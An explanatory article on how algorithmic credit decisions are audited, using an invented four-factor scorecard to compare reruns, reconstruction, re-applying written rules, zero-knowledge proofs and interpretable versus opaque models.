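# Auditing algorithmic credit decisions, and why it depends on an interpretable model

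## How an algorithmic credit decision is made and who checks it

An algorithmic credit decision is a decision to grant, price or refuse a loan based wholly or partly on the output of a statistical model. Banks rely on these models most in consumer lending, where they receive large numbers of fairly similar applications and lack the time to study each one at length. The model calculates a score from facts about the applicant, and the lender applies its own rules to that score. Auditors, who are independent of the people who made the decisions, check whether the decisions followed the lender's rules and whether those rules are sound and lawful.

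An auditor can do some of that work with only the lender's software, by running old or invented applications through it and looking at the results. Other parts require the rule itself, stated clearly enough that the auditor could work out on paper what a given applicant should have received. The difference matters because lenders can choose among models whose rules range from a short table of points to something no person could write down.

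### From the application to a score

The FDIC's *Underwriting and Loan Approval Process* (2024) defines underwriting as deciding whether an applicant is creditworthy and should get a loan. (The FDIC, or Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, insures US bank deposits and supervises many of the banks that hold them.) The data come mainly from a form the applicant fills in about income, housing and employment, and from a file the lender obtains from a credit bureau, a company that collects payment records from lenders. The main US bureaus are Equifax, TransUnion and Experian. *Retail Lending* (2021), from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, describes both sources and warns that banks carry more risk when they take an applicant's word for things they could verify.

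A scorecard is a credit model that gives points for each fact about an applicant and adds them up. Take an invented lender whose scorecard uses four facts, and two people who apply to it on the same day:

| Fact about the applicant | Points | Applicant A | Applicant B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments in the last 24 months | none: 60; one or two: 35; more: 0 | one: 35 | none: 60 |
| Share of card limit used | under 30%: 50; 30–70%: 30; over 70%: 10 | 45%: 30 | 80%: 10 |
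| Age of oldest account, in whole years | 10 or more: 40; 3–9: 25; under 3: 10 | 5 years: 25 | 2 years: 10 |
| Debt payments as a share of income | under 20%: 50; 20–40%: 30; over 40%: 5 | 25%: 30 | 30%: 30 |
| **Score** | **cut-off: 120** | **120** | **110** |

The lender approves A, whose score exactly meets the cutoff, and refuses B. A has missed a payment in the period and B hasn't, but B is close to the card limit and has a short credit history. B loses more points for those two things than it gains for the clean payment record.

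Points like these come from the records of past borrowers. According to the FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a manual chapter whose text dates from 2007, the development sample normally holds at least 1,000 accounts that went well, 1,000 that went badly and about 750 rejected applications. Modelers have to estimate how the rejected applicants would have paid. They then search for the characteristics that best separate good accounts from bad, sometimes starting with hundreds and keeping far fewer.

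Bücker, Szepannek and colleagues (2020), in *Transparency, Auditability and eXplainability of Machine Learning Models in Credit Scoring*, built a scorecard from 10,459 records of applicants for home-equity credit lines. They cut each variable into bands, merged some bands by hand, and fitted a logistic regression, a standard method where each variable adds its own amount to the logarithm of the odds. The final model used sixteen variables. They scaled the scores so that 500 points meant odds of 50 to 1 against serious arrears (more than 90 days overdue within two years) and every 20 points more doubled the odds, so 520 points meant 100 to 1.

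The invented lender's points have no such scale. They only rank applicants, and the FDIC considers that all most scores do by themselves. To estimate how many applicants with a score of 120 will default, the lender has to count how many earlier borrowers with that score did. The actual rate can be higher than predicted. In the FDIC's illustration, a credit bureau's chart predicts one bad account in 20 at a certain score, but the bank finds five in 20.

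Errors in the data carry over into the score. Some banks have not reported customers' card limits to the bureaus, and the FDIC explains that a scoring model might then use the customer's highest past balance instead. Suppose A owes $4,500 on a card with a $10,000 limit and has never owed more than $6,000. A is using 45% of the limit, which earns 30 points. If the limit is missing and the model uses $6,000 instead, the share becomes 75%, which earns 10 points, and A's score falls to 100. The lender would now refuse A, even though the scorecard worked correctly.

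### From the score to an answer

The cut-off is the lowest score at which the lender approves an application. Setting it is a business choice, since a lower cut-off brings in more customers but also more losses. Lenders may set different cut-offs for different populations, and some have a person review applications that score within a certain band. If the invented lender had a band from 110 to 119, B's application would have gone to an underwriter instead of being refused outright.

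Lenders also apply policy rules alongside the score. The OCC lists several common ones, including a minimum income, a limit on monthly debt payments relative to monthly income, and a comparison of total debt with annual income. An applicant can score well and still fail one of these rules. The score, cut-off and policy rules together make up the decision rule, which turns an applicant's data into an outcome. The example of A and B assumes that no policy rule prevents approval.

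Lending software typically sorts applications into four groups: automatic approval, automatic refusal, recommended approval and recommended refusal. The OCC reports that most applications for unsecured loans are decided automatically, while the recommendations generally go to an employee who underwrites the loan by hand. Loans with collateral usually get some human review too, because someone has to consider the value of the car or house. The OCC wants a clear audit trail in every case.

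After approving an applicant, the lender sets the interest rate. Some lenders charge everyone the same rate for a product. Others use risk-based pricing, under which a lower score means a higher rate, so A, whose score is exactly on the cut-off, could expect to pay close to the most the lender charges. If the rate is above the market, safer customers take cheaper offers elsewhere and the lender is left with people who will accept credit at almost any rate. US law requires the lender to notify B of the refusal within a set time.

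A person can also decide against the score, which is called an override. Approving an applicant below the cut-off is a low-side override, as when a loan officer approves B after learning that B paid off most of the card last week. Refusing an applicant above the cut-off is a high-side override, as when an officer refuses A because A's employer is about to close. Both officers may well be right, since they know something that the score leaves out.

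The FDIC nevertheless wants banks to be very cautious about overrides, and treats a high volume of them as equivalent to having no cut-off. It allows for a temporary rise when a bank adopts a new system that staff don't yet trust. Overrides also make the model harder to evaluate. If officers approve only the low scorers who seem promising to them, the later repayment record of low scorers reflects the officers' judgment as well as the quality of the scorecard.

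### Who checks the decisions

Banks commonly divide the checking among three "lines of defense", with public supervisors outside the bank as a further check.

The business that makes the loans and owns the model is the first line of defense. Its managers watch credit losses above all, because losses hurt their own results. A simple test of the scorecard is whether the share of customers who fall behind on payments rises as scores fall. The managers also have to keep lending within the bank's limits. Because they have an interest in lending more, the bank does not rely on their checks alone.

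Independent risk and compliance staff form the second line. The risk staff look for poor data, weak assumptions and uses the model wasn't designed for. *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC issued together in April 2026, describes the aim as "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by experts who are independent enough to stay objective and have enough standing in the bank to get things changed.

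That guidance covers only part of the decision rule, however. The agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories, and they exclude simple arithmetic and rule-based software with no such theory behind it. A minimum-income rule is not a model under this definition, though it may turn away as many people as the score does. Reviewers who work only from the bank's list of models could miss it.

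Compliance staff look for two kinds of unlawful discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating an applicant differently because of a protected trait such as race or sex. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral rule burdens a protected group more than others without sufficient justification. Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026), in *The Fair Lending Model*, interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, vendors and regulators about this work in the United States. Every interviewee at an institution subject to the fair lending laws described a dedicated unit for it. The researchers recruited interviewees partly through their own contacts and referrals, so the sample may leave out lenders with weaker programs.

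These teams check a model's inputs for protected traits and close stand-ins for them, and some institutions keep red, yellow and green lists of variables. The age of the oldest account might well go on the yellow list, for further analysis, because a 20-year-old is unlikely to have a ten-year-old account and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers age. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau recently removed disparate impact from the regulation that implements the Act, but Black and colleagues point out that courts have consistently read the Act itself to include it.

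Internal audit is the third line. Its staff sample loan files and check them against the bank's policies and the law, as the OCC's *Lending and Loan Portfolio Risk Management* (2026) sets out. In many banks they also audit the other checkers. They generally judge whether a model was validated rigorously rather than repeat the validation themselves. They typically find exceptions, which are decisions in the sample that depart from a rule, the bank's policy or the law. A very large number of policy exceptions across a loan portfolio may mean that the bank is taking risks its board never chose, or that the policy is too strict to follow in practice. If there are none, the policy may be too vague to breach.

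Small banks do not always have all three lines. The OCC accepts that some community banks with standard products can operate without a separate risk function if internal controls and audit cover the lending.

Supervisors, the public authorities that examine banks, look for all of these faults, though often indirectly. FDIC examiners review selected parts of the bank's own validation and judge its quality, rather than validating the model themselves. They can examine a bank for discrimination without waiting for a complaint. Black and colleagues contrast this with US employment law, where the responsible agency acts almost entirely on complaints.

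### Interpretable and opaque models

Each of these checkers will at some point want to know why an applicant got a particular result. With the invented lender's scorecard, they can find out in a minute. It uses four facts with three bands each, which gives 81 combinations. Of these, 40 reach the cut-off, and an auditor could print the full list on a sheet of paper. A model like this is interpretable, meaning that a trained person can read its rule, state it and apply it to a new case without the software. The scorecard adds up points for each fact, so cutting card use from 45% to 25% adds 20 points for every applicant, regardless of the other three facts. Bücker and colleagues give this additive form as a reason why logistic regression was still the industry standard when they wrote. Auditors were used to it, and a lender could break a refusal down into the effects of single variables.

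A lender can replace the scorecard with several hundred decision trees. A decision tree is a sequence of yes-or-no questions that ends in a number. The first question might be whether the applicant uses more than 60% of the card limit, and the next, if so, whether the oldest account is under four years old. In one common design, called boosting, the software builds each new tree to reduce the errors left by the earlier trees, then adds up the numbers from all the trees to get the score. A single tree is easy to read, but the effect of card use now depends on the answers to other questions, in a different way in each tree. An auditor can therefore no longer look up how much a drop in card use from 45% to 25% changes the score.

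Such a model is opaque, meaning that its rule is too complex, or too closely guarded, for a person to state. An auditor who has A's stored data and the right version of the software can still rerun the application and confirm the old score, but cannot apply the rule independently to A or to anyone else. Bauer, Gill and colleagues (2025) point out in *Explaining Explainability* that if the lender's own staff cannot follow a score, they have trouble telling whether it is wrong, and so whether to correct or override it.

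Secrecy can make even a simple rule opaque. Bauer and colleagues describe a case that the Court of Justice of the European Union decided in February 2025. A mobile phone company in Austria had turned a customer down because of a poor credit score from Dun & Bradstreet Austria. She later obtained a score that showed very good credit standing, but when she asked Dun & Bradstreet how it had calculated the original one, it invoked trade secrets. The Court held that trade secrecy is not an absolute defense against the right to an explanation.

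Bank auditors have the same difficulty with products from outside suppliers. Credit bureaus keep most details of their scores confidential, and the Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies acknowledge that a bank may never receive the code or data behind a model it buys. If the invented lender replaced its first three facts with a single bureau score, the scorecard would be shorter, but an auditor could trace A's result only as far as that score.

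## Reconstructing a past decision and applying its rule to other applicants

Suppose an auditor reviews a credit decision on applicant A six months later. Rerunning the decision means putting A's stored data through the same software and comparing the new result with the old one. Reconstructing it means using the lender's records to establish which data, model version and rules produced the result, and whether a person intervened. Re-applying the rule means using the written scorecard, cut-off and policy rules to work out, without the lender's software, what decision A should have received. The auditor can then apply the same rule to any other applicant.

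A lender can be good at reconstructing past decisions and bad at showing how their rule applies to other applicants, or the reverse. If it archives every version of its software, it can rerun thousands of old decisions overnight, even if nobody on the staff can explain a particular result. If it has a clear scorecard but poor archives, an auditor can work out the rule's result for any set of facts but may not know which facts the lender had when it made the decision.

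### The records an auditor needs

The lender has to keep the data as they stood on the day of the decision, because credit files change often. If B pays off most of the card, a bureau file pulled a month later might show 20% of the limit in use instead of 80%, and B's score would rise from 110 to 150. An auditor who used the newer file would conclude that the lender had refused someone well above its cut-off.

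Rules also change. If the lender raised its cut-off from 110 to 120 in March, refusing B was correct in April but would have been an exception in February. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016), a law review article on overseeing automated decisions, describes systems that update their own rule after every decision, so any disclosed version is already out of date. A lender with such a system would have to record which version it used for each applicant.

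The steps that turn raw data into model inputs are easy to forget. In their home-equity scorecard, Bücker and colleagues added eleven variables to mark records where information was missing or invalid, or where the bureau had no data. They also merged two neighboring bands of "months since the most recent delinquency" because the default rates in the original bands did not move steadily in one direction. An auditor needs to know about the extra variables to compute a score, and about the merged bands to judge whether the banding is reasonable. According to Bücker and colleagues, the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, expects firms to document their data, calculations and code well enough for someone to replicate the model.

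| Record | To rerun | To reconstruct | To re-apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant's data on the day | As stored for the software | With source and date | As they arrived, before any processing |
| Data preparation | Working code | Version in use | Written definition of each input |
| Model | Working software | Version in use | Points for each fact |
| Cut-off and policy rules | Settings in the software | Versions in force and who approved them | Written rules |
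| Overrides | Not used | Who, when and why | Needed to tell an override from a fault |
| Reasons given to the applicant | Not used | Copy of the notice | Useful for comparison with the points lost |

### How long lenders have to keep them

In the United States, the main rule is Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. *§ 1002.12 Record retention*, on the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's website, requires a lender to keep the records of a consumer application for 25 months after notifying the applicant of its decision. The period is 12 months for business credit, or 60 days if the business has revenue above $1 million, unless the business asks within those 60 days for the reasons for the decision or for the records to be kept. A lender that learns it is under investigation, or that someone has sued it under the Act, must keep the records until the matter is closed.

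The file has to contain the application, any other recorded information the lender used to evaluate it, the notice of the decision and the statement of reasons. The list does not mention the model version or the cut-off. A cut-off could arguably count as "recorded information used in evaluating the application", but the rule is much more explicit about unsolicited offers of credit, for which the lender must keep its list of criteria, including those that determine who will actually get the credit. According to the CFPB's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.12*, a lender that types items from a written application into a computer and decides mechanically on those items alone may keep only what it typed in, instead of the full form.

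Examiners can ask for much more than the records Regulation B names. The FDIC's *IV. Fair Lending*, an appendix to its examination manual dated August 2025, lists what to obtain for each scorecard: all the variables and their possible values, every cut-off during the examination period with the reasons for any change, the number of overrides, and the method for choosing the reasons given in refusal notices. The FDIC calls the appendix a menu, so examiners will not always want everything on it, but a lender that kept only the records Regulation B names would struggle to answer such a request.

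Applicants can also sue after the lender is no longer required to keep their file. The Federal Register's *Equal Credit Opportunity (Regulation B)* (2011) gives a five-year time limit for civil actions. For almost three of those years, an applicant can challenge a decision whose records the lender was allowed to destroy.

*Article 12* of the European Union's AI Act, in the European Commission's online edition, requires high-risk AI systems, including those for credit scoring, to be capable of automatically recording events throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people spot risks and substantial modifications and monitor how the system performs in use. The article prescribes minimum contents only for certain biometric systems, so a bank has to decide for itself what a credit log should hold. *Article 26*, in the same edition, requires companies that use a high-risk system to keep its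 logs for at least six months. Article 19, which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute reproduces online, sets the same minimum for companies that provide the systems. Financial institutions keep the logs with the documentation that financial services law already requires, which may mean a longer period.

These logging rules do not apply to credit scoring yet. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the text of an amending regulation, gives their starting date as December 2, 2027. A model already in use by then falls under the rules only if its design later changes significantly.

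### A fault that a rerun repeats

Suppose the invented lender's software has a fault. The scorecard gives points for the age of the oldest account, but the code that prepares the data uses the newest account. A's oldest account is five years old, but A opened a store card last year, so the code reports an account age of one year and A gets 10 points instead of 25. This lowers A's total from 120 to 105, and the lender refuses A. B has only one account, so the fault doesn't change B's score of 110.

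The bank's audit team reruns the month's decisions. A scores 105 again, B scores 110 again, and every other result also matches, so the team reports perfect agreement. This suggests that nobody altered the results afterward and that the archived software is the version the lender used. But the same faulty code produced both sets of figures, so rerunning more files would produce more matches without exposing the fault.

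Another auditor applies the written scorecard to A's bureau file and gives A 25 points for an account that is five years old. A's score comes to 120, so the refusal is an exception. The 15-point gap suggests an error in account age, the only fact on the scorecard where a single wrong band changes the score by that much. The refusal notice is probably wrong as well. If it said the credit history was too short, A had a right to an explanation but received a false one.

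This works only if the auditor starts from the bureau file. If the lender had kept only the processed account age of one year, the auditor would award 10 points and also arrive at 105. US rules allow lenders to keep only what they typed in, which creates the same problem for the application form. If a clerk enters a monthly income of $5,200 as $2,500, the lender may be able to keep the wrong figure and throw away the form with the right one.

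The auditor also has to pick a file that the fault affects. Re-applying the scorecard to B would not have revealed the fault, which is one reason sample size matters.

When an auditor finds a disagreement, either side could be wrong. The modelers may have developed the points from the newest account, in which case the mistake is in the write-up of the scorecard. To find out, the auditor has to reconstruct how the model was developed and check which date the development sample contained. The lender can't simply point to its documents, either. For a bank's reviews of its own lending, the FDIC's checklist includes the question of whether reviewers look for differences between actual and stated standards and base their evaluation on the actual ones.

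Parts of this audit do not require an interpretable model. If the lender replaced the scorecard with several hundred decision trees, an auditor could still calculate A's account age from the bureau file, needing only a written definition of that input, and see that the figure of one year was wrong. The auditor could also run the trees in a second program to catch arithmetic errors in the lender's program.

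The auditor could not form an independent view of the result. Suppose that correcting the account age raises A's score under the trees by nine points. The auditor cannot tell whether it should have risen by nine, by 15 or not at all, and the second program would repeat any mistake in the trees. With the scorecard, the auditor can see that the lender meant a five-year-old account to earn 15 points more than a one-year-old one, and can ask whether that is sensible.

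### What else an auditor can do with a written rule

An auditor can find some errors in a written rule before anyone affected by them has applied. Suppose the lender's credit policy requires an underwriter to review everyone who has missed three or more payments in the last 24 months. Those applicants get no points for payment history, but they can still reach the cut-off through four of the 40 passing combinations. For example, one of them with low card use, an account more than ten years old and debt payments at 30% of income scores exactly 120. Unless a separate policy rule sends that person to an underwriter, the software will automatically approve the application, which conflicts with the credit policy.

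The auditor can also work out whom the account-age fault could have hurt. Of the 14 combinations that earn approval with an oldest account of three to nine years, five fall below the cut-off when the code awards 10 points instead of 25. Of the 17 with an oldest account of ten years or more, up to eight do, depending on how recent the newest account is. The lender can search its refusals for people in those 13 groups. Rerunning all the refusals through corrected software would also find them, and would be the practical method with an opaque model. With the written rule, the auditor can estimate the damage before anyone repairs the software, and can later test the repair against the rule.

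Software sometimes contains two rules where the documents describe one. Suppose the lender's program uses a cut-off of 105 for people who apply through a car dealer and 120 for everyone else. A dealer's customer with the same facts as B gets a loan, while B does not. Rerunning the program reproduces both decisions, so it doesn't reveal the second rule. Under the written rule, both applicants score 110 and the lender should have refused both. Lenders can have good reasons for separate cut-offs, but the auditor now knows to ask for them. Examiners who follow the FDIC's list would ask early on, since its first item is the number of scorecards for each product and how they relate to each other.

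### Proving that everyone faced the same rule

A defender of opaque models could argue that auditors don't need to be able to read a rule to confirm that it was applied consistently. A loan officer's standards may shift during the day, but a fixed version of a program applies the same function to every applicant. If the lender can show that it used that version throughout, then A and B faced the same rule.

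Kroll and colleagues develop this idea as procedural regularity, which means that decisions follow an announced set of rules, applied consistently in each case. The decision-maker must fix and record the policy before knowing who the applicants are, and use the same policy for all of them. Each decision must also be reproducible from the policy and the inputs, and no interested party may control any random element in it.

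They argue that publishing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient for this. It may be undesirable because lenders have trade secrets and applicants have private data. It may also be of little use, because people can read a published rule and still wonder whether the lender applied it to them. A paper scorecard has this second problem too, since an applicant could study every line without learning whether it matches the program that ran.

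Their alternative starts with a cryptographic commitment. The lender computes a short string from its program and publishes the string on a known date. Nobody can work out the program from the string, and the lender cannot later produce a different program that fits it. If the lender does this in January and A applies in February, the lender can show a court that it did not rewrite the rule with A in mind.

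The next step is a zero-knowledge proof, which lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The lender commits separately to its policy, to applicant A's data and to the decision on A. It then proves that applying the policy to the data gives that decision. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the policy or the data. If the proofs for A and applicant B refer to the same policy commitment, the lender applied the same policy to both.

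*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) explains that in such proofs, the prover rewrites the computation as a series of additions and multiplications with the form C(x, w) = y, where x is the public input, w is the secret and y is the public result. For the invented lender, w would include the points table and A's bureau file, and y would be the refusal. The checker becomes convinced that some w makes the equation true without seeing w. The prover represents operations that don't reduce easily to addition and multiplication as lookups in a precomputed table.

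One framework, applied to the auditing of financial risk models, lets a company prove that an approved model produced a particular result from approved data. The paper presenting it cites the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars ran differently under test than on the road. A lender could similarly show auditors a harmless model and use another one on customers. This is much harder if the lender has to tie each live decision to a committed model.

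Researchers have begun to try these proofs on lending data. Uddin, Orpita and colleagues (2026), in *ZK-SR117*, used 409,905 US mortgage applications from 2022 and a logistic regression based on income, loan amount, debt-to-income ratio and loan-to-property-value ratio. They wanted to prove the gap between white and nonwhite applicants in the model's favorable outcomes without revealing the model. They split 32,768 applications into 32 batches and produced a proof for each in under four seconds. All 32 proofs passed, and the gap was within 0.0029 of the true value in the held-out test data. They did the same for calibration error, which measures how far predicted probabilities are from actual results, in roughly 15 seconds a batch.

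Their model was about as simple as credit models get, and their software could not handle boosted trees without custom work. *ZKBoost* (2026), written partly at JPMorgan's AI research group, deals with models closer to those that lenders might want to keep secret. It presents the first zero-knowledge proof of training for boosted trees, with credit risk among the intended uses. However, the lender has to interact with the checker, and the paper leaves a publicly verifiable version to future work.

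Proving that a large model produced a particular output still takes a lot of computation. In a test in *zkComposer* (2026), a system called zkGPT took 147.7 seconds on a 192-core machine to prove that a language model had produced 64 tokens (words or parts of words). Generating them took less than a tenth of a second. Credit models are usually far smaller, so proving time may not be the main obstacle for lenders.

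The lender with the faulty code could also use this technology. In January it would commit to its program, including the account-age mistake. In February it would refuse A and prove that the committed program, applied to A's committed bureau file, gives a refusal. That proof would be valid, and so would the one for B. Kroll and colleagues accept this limit. They write that procedural regularity does not guarantee that the practices are good policy, and that proving software matches its specification leaves open whether the specification is correct or lawful.

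Uddin and colleagues' mortgage records contained a placeholder code that the model treated as a real number, which distorted the fairness gap they were trying to prove. They noticed because the value was so extreme that it also disrupted the proving process. An ordinary wrong value, such as one year instead of five, would probably have gone unnoticed. They fixed the problem by publishing rules for preparing the data and checking every record against them.

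Defenders of the technology have a good answer to the faulty-code example, which is that the lender can prove more about its program. Kroll and colleagues suggest proving that a credit score would have been the same if the applicant's gender were reversed. *FairZK* (2025) describes a way to prove that a secret model achieves a certain fairness score, using the model and some aggregate facts about the data. The lender could similarly try to prove that opening a new account never changes the points for account age, and the failed proof would reveal the fault. Better still, it could prove that the program matches the written scorecard for every possible applicant, which no auditor could establish from a sample.

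Both of those proofs would work, but they depend on a written statement of what the program is supposed to do. A scorecard's table of points is that statement. If the model is made of several hundred trees, people can write down separate properties it should have, but the proofs will cover only those properties.

### What consistency leaves open

An auditor can use evidence of consistent execution to check whether the lender used the model version it had approved, whether it changed the rule after seeing who had applied, and whether it ran A and B through the same program. These checks don't require an interpretable model, because reruns give some support for the answers and well-designed proofs can give much more, even when nobody can read the model.

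A proof leaves other questions open, however good it is. The input data may be wrong, the program may depart from the lender's policy, and the policy may be unwise or unlawful. The lender may also have chosen which data the proof covers. In the system Uddin and colleagues tested, a bank could remove awkward applications from the pool before the random draw. They propose making banks commit to the pool when they submit their regulatory filings, but have not built that part. They also point out that a digital signature shows that a validator approved a model, but not that the validator did any real work. In their view, approval without genuine scrutiny is arguably the main way oversight of bank models fails in practice.

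Human underwriters are hard to audit too. According to the *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B*, which the Federal Reserve reproduces as amended in July 2026, scoring systems generally treat applicants objectively, and the risk of disparate treatment arises where individuals use discretion. An auditor can't rerun a loan officer's decision, because the officer will remember the case and may know how the loan turned out. Even an opaque credit model will usually give the same answer for the same file, although a language model may not. For a human decision, the auditor has the notes in the file and whatever explanation the officer gives later. The FDIC's checklist therefore includes whether a bank verifies those explanations and whether the facts the officer relied on at the time support the stated reasons for a refusal.

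When an officer overrides B's refusal because B has paid off most of the card, an auditor cannot tell from a note reading "card paid down" how the lender should treat the next applicant. The lender could turn the override into a rule by counting any verified payment made since the bureau last updated its file. B would then score 150 and need no override, and the auditor could look for other people the lender had refused shortly after they paid down a card.

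## Choosing a model whose rule an auditor can read

The kind of model a lender picks mainly determines how much of its decision rule an auditor can write down. In *Integrating traditional and non-traditional model risk frameworks in credit scoring*, Du Toit, Schutte and Raubenheimer (2024) cite a definition of interpretability as how consistently a person can predict the model's output. This definition suits auditing well because an auditor can test it directly by applying the written rule to an invented applicant and comparing the result with the software's.

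### How coefficients become points

A scorecard is usually a logistic regression rewritten as a table. The regression estimates p, the probability that an applicant will repay, with this formula:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ

Each x is a fact about the applicant, and each b is a coefficient that the software fits to the records of past borrowers. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of repayment. Because few facts have a straight-line relationship with this logarithm, modelers usually divide each fact's values into bands and replace each value with its band's "weight of evidence". *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire, 2026) defines this as the logarithm of the ratio of the band's share of all good accounts to its share of all bad accounts.

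Suppose a lender has 1,000 good and 1,000 bad accounts, and the regression gives card use a coefficient of 0.8. On the scale that Bücker and colleagues used, where 20 points double the odds, one unit of log-odds is worth 20 / ln 2, or about 28.9 points. Each band therefore earns 28.9 × 0.8 × its weight of evidence:

| Share of card limit used | Good accounts | Bad accounts | Weight of evidence | Points | Points after adding 23 |
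|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30% | 500 | 250 | 0.69 | 16 | 39 |
| 30–70% | 350 | 350 | 0 | 0 | 23 |
| Over 70% | 150 | 400 | −0.98 | −23 | 0 |

The lender adds 23 to every band to avoid negative points and adjusts the constant to compensate. An auditor can follow every step from the counts of accounts to the final column. The auditor can also see that the 39 points between the top and bottom bands mean nearly four times the odds of repayment, and ask the modelers whether they believe the difference is that large.

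An auditor could print all 81 of the invented lender's combinations, but the list grows quickly as the lender adds facts. Bücker and colleagues' scorecard has sixteen variables, and with only three bands each, they would give 43 million combinations, too many to print. Scoring one applicant would still take only sixteen lookups and a sum.

With a thousand inputs, the formula has the same form, but the auditor can no longer use it in practice. At ten seconds a lookup, scoring one applicant by hand would take almost three hours. The inputs would also overlap. A lender might measure card use over one, three, six and twelve months, and the regression might give a positive coefficient to one measure and a negative one to the next. No single row would then show how paying off a card changes an applicant's score, so an auditor who reached the right total still couldn't tell whether the rule was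 sensible.

### Rule lists and curves

A rule list is even easier to apply than a scorecard. The invented lender could use this one, reading down until a line fits:

1. If the applicant has missed three or more payments in 24 months, refuse.
2. Otherwise, if card use is under 30%, approve.
3. Otherwise, if the oldest account is at least three years old and debt payments take less than 40% of income, approve.
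4. Otherwise, refuse.

Applicant A gets a loan under the third rule and applicant B is refused under the fourth, as with the scorecard. However, the list sorts people into only a few groups, so it treats someone using 31% of a card limit the same as someone using 95%, and the lender can't tighten lending slightly by raising a cut-off. Long lists are also harder to read than they look, because the fortieth rule applies only to people who matched none of the first 39.

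In 2018, in an early public contest, the scoring company FICO invited researchers to build accurate and explainable models from the home-equity records that Bücker and colleagues later used. A team from IBM won with a small set of rules. Cynthia Rudin of Duke University and her co-authors entered a model that sorted related inputs into small groups, calculated a risk for each group and combined the results. It was about as accurate as the opaque models they had tried. Rudin later argued that lenders and courts should stop explaining opaque models and use interpretable ones instead. The contest was a favorable test for that argument, though, because the data consisted of only 23 bureau variables, which had already been summarized.

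An additive model with one curve per input keeps the scorecard's structure but drops the bands. Under the invented lender's scorecard, an applicant who goes from using 29% of the card limit to 31% loses 20 points at once. A curve would spread that loss over the whole range. The auditor reads one value from each curve and adds them up, which takes about as much work as using a scorecard but is slightly less exact.

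Someone has to check each curve for bends that nobody intended, which is reasonable with twenty curves but not with a thousand. The model also assumes that paying off a card helps everyone by the same amount, regardless of their other inputs. Modelers can relax this assumption by adding a grid for a pair of inputs, such as card use and account age. An auditor can read a few such grids, but twenty inputs form 190 pairs. People also disagree about which models are interpretable. Bücker and colleagues counted a logistic regression with smooth curves among their "black-box" challengers, although an auditor could read its curves one by one.

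### Trees with and without a constraint

Lenders that want boosted trees can restrict them so that a better input never lowers the score. The software rejects any question in a tree that would break this condition, and if every tree satisfies it, their sum does too.

An auditor still can't work out A's score from these trees by hand, but can check some decisions without the software. If the lender approved A, it should also approve anyone who has no missed payments but otherwise matches A, provided they pass the policy rules. A refusal would be an exception. The auditor can't compare A with B this way, because B has the better payment record but A has the lower card use.

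Such comparisons become rarer as a model uses more facts about each applicant. If two applicants were equally likely to be ahead on each fact, and the facts were unrelated, one of them would be ahead on all four facts in one pair out of eight. With sixteen facts, this would happen in about one pair out of 33,000. Real credit facts tend to go together, which makes such pairs more common, but an auditor of a large model would probably still need to invent test cases instead of finding them in the files.

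The constraint also requires someone to decide which direction is better. FICO's contest prescribed the direction for some variables, so Bücker and colleagues had to merge their two delinquency bands. The irregularity they removed might have been noise or a real pattern among borrowers.

Without the constraint, an auditor can't make even these comparisons. For a model with 300 trees, each four questions deep, the auditor would have to answer up to 1,200 questions per applicant. A modest neural network, with 20 inputs and two layers of 64 units, has more than 5,000 weights to multiply and add. A person could do the arithmetic for A but would learn almost nothing about B. Auditors of such models depend on outside tests and explanation tools. The economists Laura Blattner, Scott Nelson and Jann Spiess have modeled this arrangement.

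### What readability costs in accuracy

Researchers usually compare credit models by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUC is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. The AUC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect model.

For about a decade, the usual reference point was a 2015 benchmark by Stefan Lessmann and co-authors, who compared 41 methods on several credit datasets. Kanziga and colleagues summarize its result as a gain of three to five AUC points (0.03 to 0.05) for ensembles, which combine many small models. Their own tests used records of credit-card customers in Taiwan and a survey of people in Kenya, Rwanda, Tanzania and Uganda. They compared a logistic regression, the boosted-tree program XGBoost, and a hybrid of a regression and boosted trees. The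 differences they report imply these scores:

| Data | What the models predict | Logistic regression | XGBoost | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Default | 0.719 | 0.775 | 0.776 |
| East Africa | Owning a bank account | 0.854 | 0.873 | 0.869 |

In Taiwan, the regression ranked about 72 of every 100 pairs correctly and XGBoost about 78, a substantial difference for a lender with many customers. In East Africa, the gap was about a third as large, and the models predicted who had a bank account rather than who would repay.

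Only part of a gap like Taiwan's comes from requiring a readable rule. Boosted trees can beat a regression by finding curves that it missed, or by finding combinations of inputs whose effects depend on each other. Better bands or an additive model can recover the curves and keep the rule readable. Only the combinations require more than one curve per input, and comparing a regression with XGBoost doesn't show how much of the gap comes from curves and how much from combinations.

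AUC also doesn't show how many decisions would change. It counts every pair equally, including pairs of applicants who are both far above the cut-off and would get loans under any model. A lender deciding whether to give up its scorecard would learn more by running both models on past applications and counting the applicants whose decisions change, although it would have to estimate how the applicants it refused would have repaid.

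### The case for a complex model

Some of the people who move across the cut-off are good borrowers whom the scorecard would have refused. Bauer and colleagues argue that simple models often give similar scores to borrowers with very different risks, so the lender charges them all an average price or refuses the whole group. They expect this to hurt new entrants, self-employed people and people with little or no credit history, especially in a downturn, when lenders tighten their standards.

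For example, B loses 30 points on the scorecard because B's oldest account is two years old instead of ten, although B has never missed a payment in that time. A more flexible model might give a short history much less weight when the applicant has a clean record, a steady income and regular rent payments. It could then approve B and refuse another applicant with the same 110 points.

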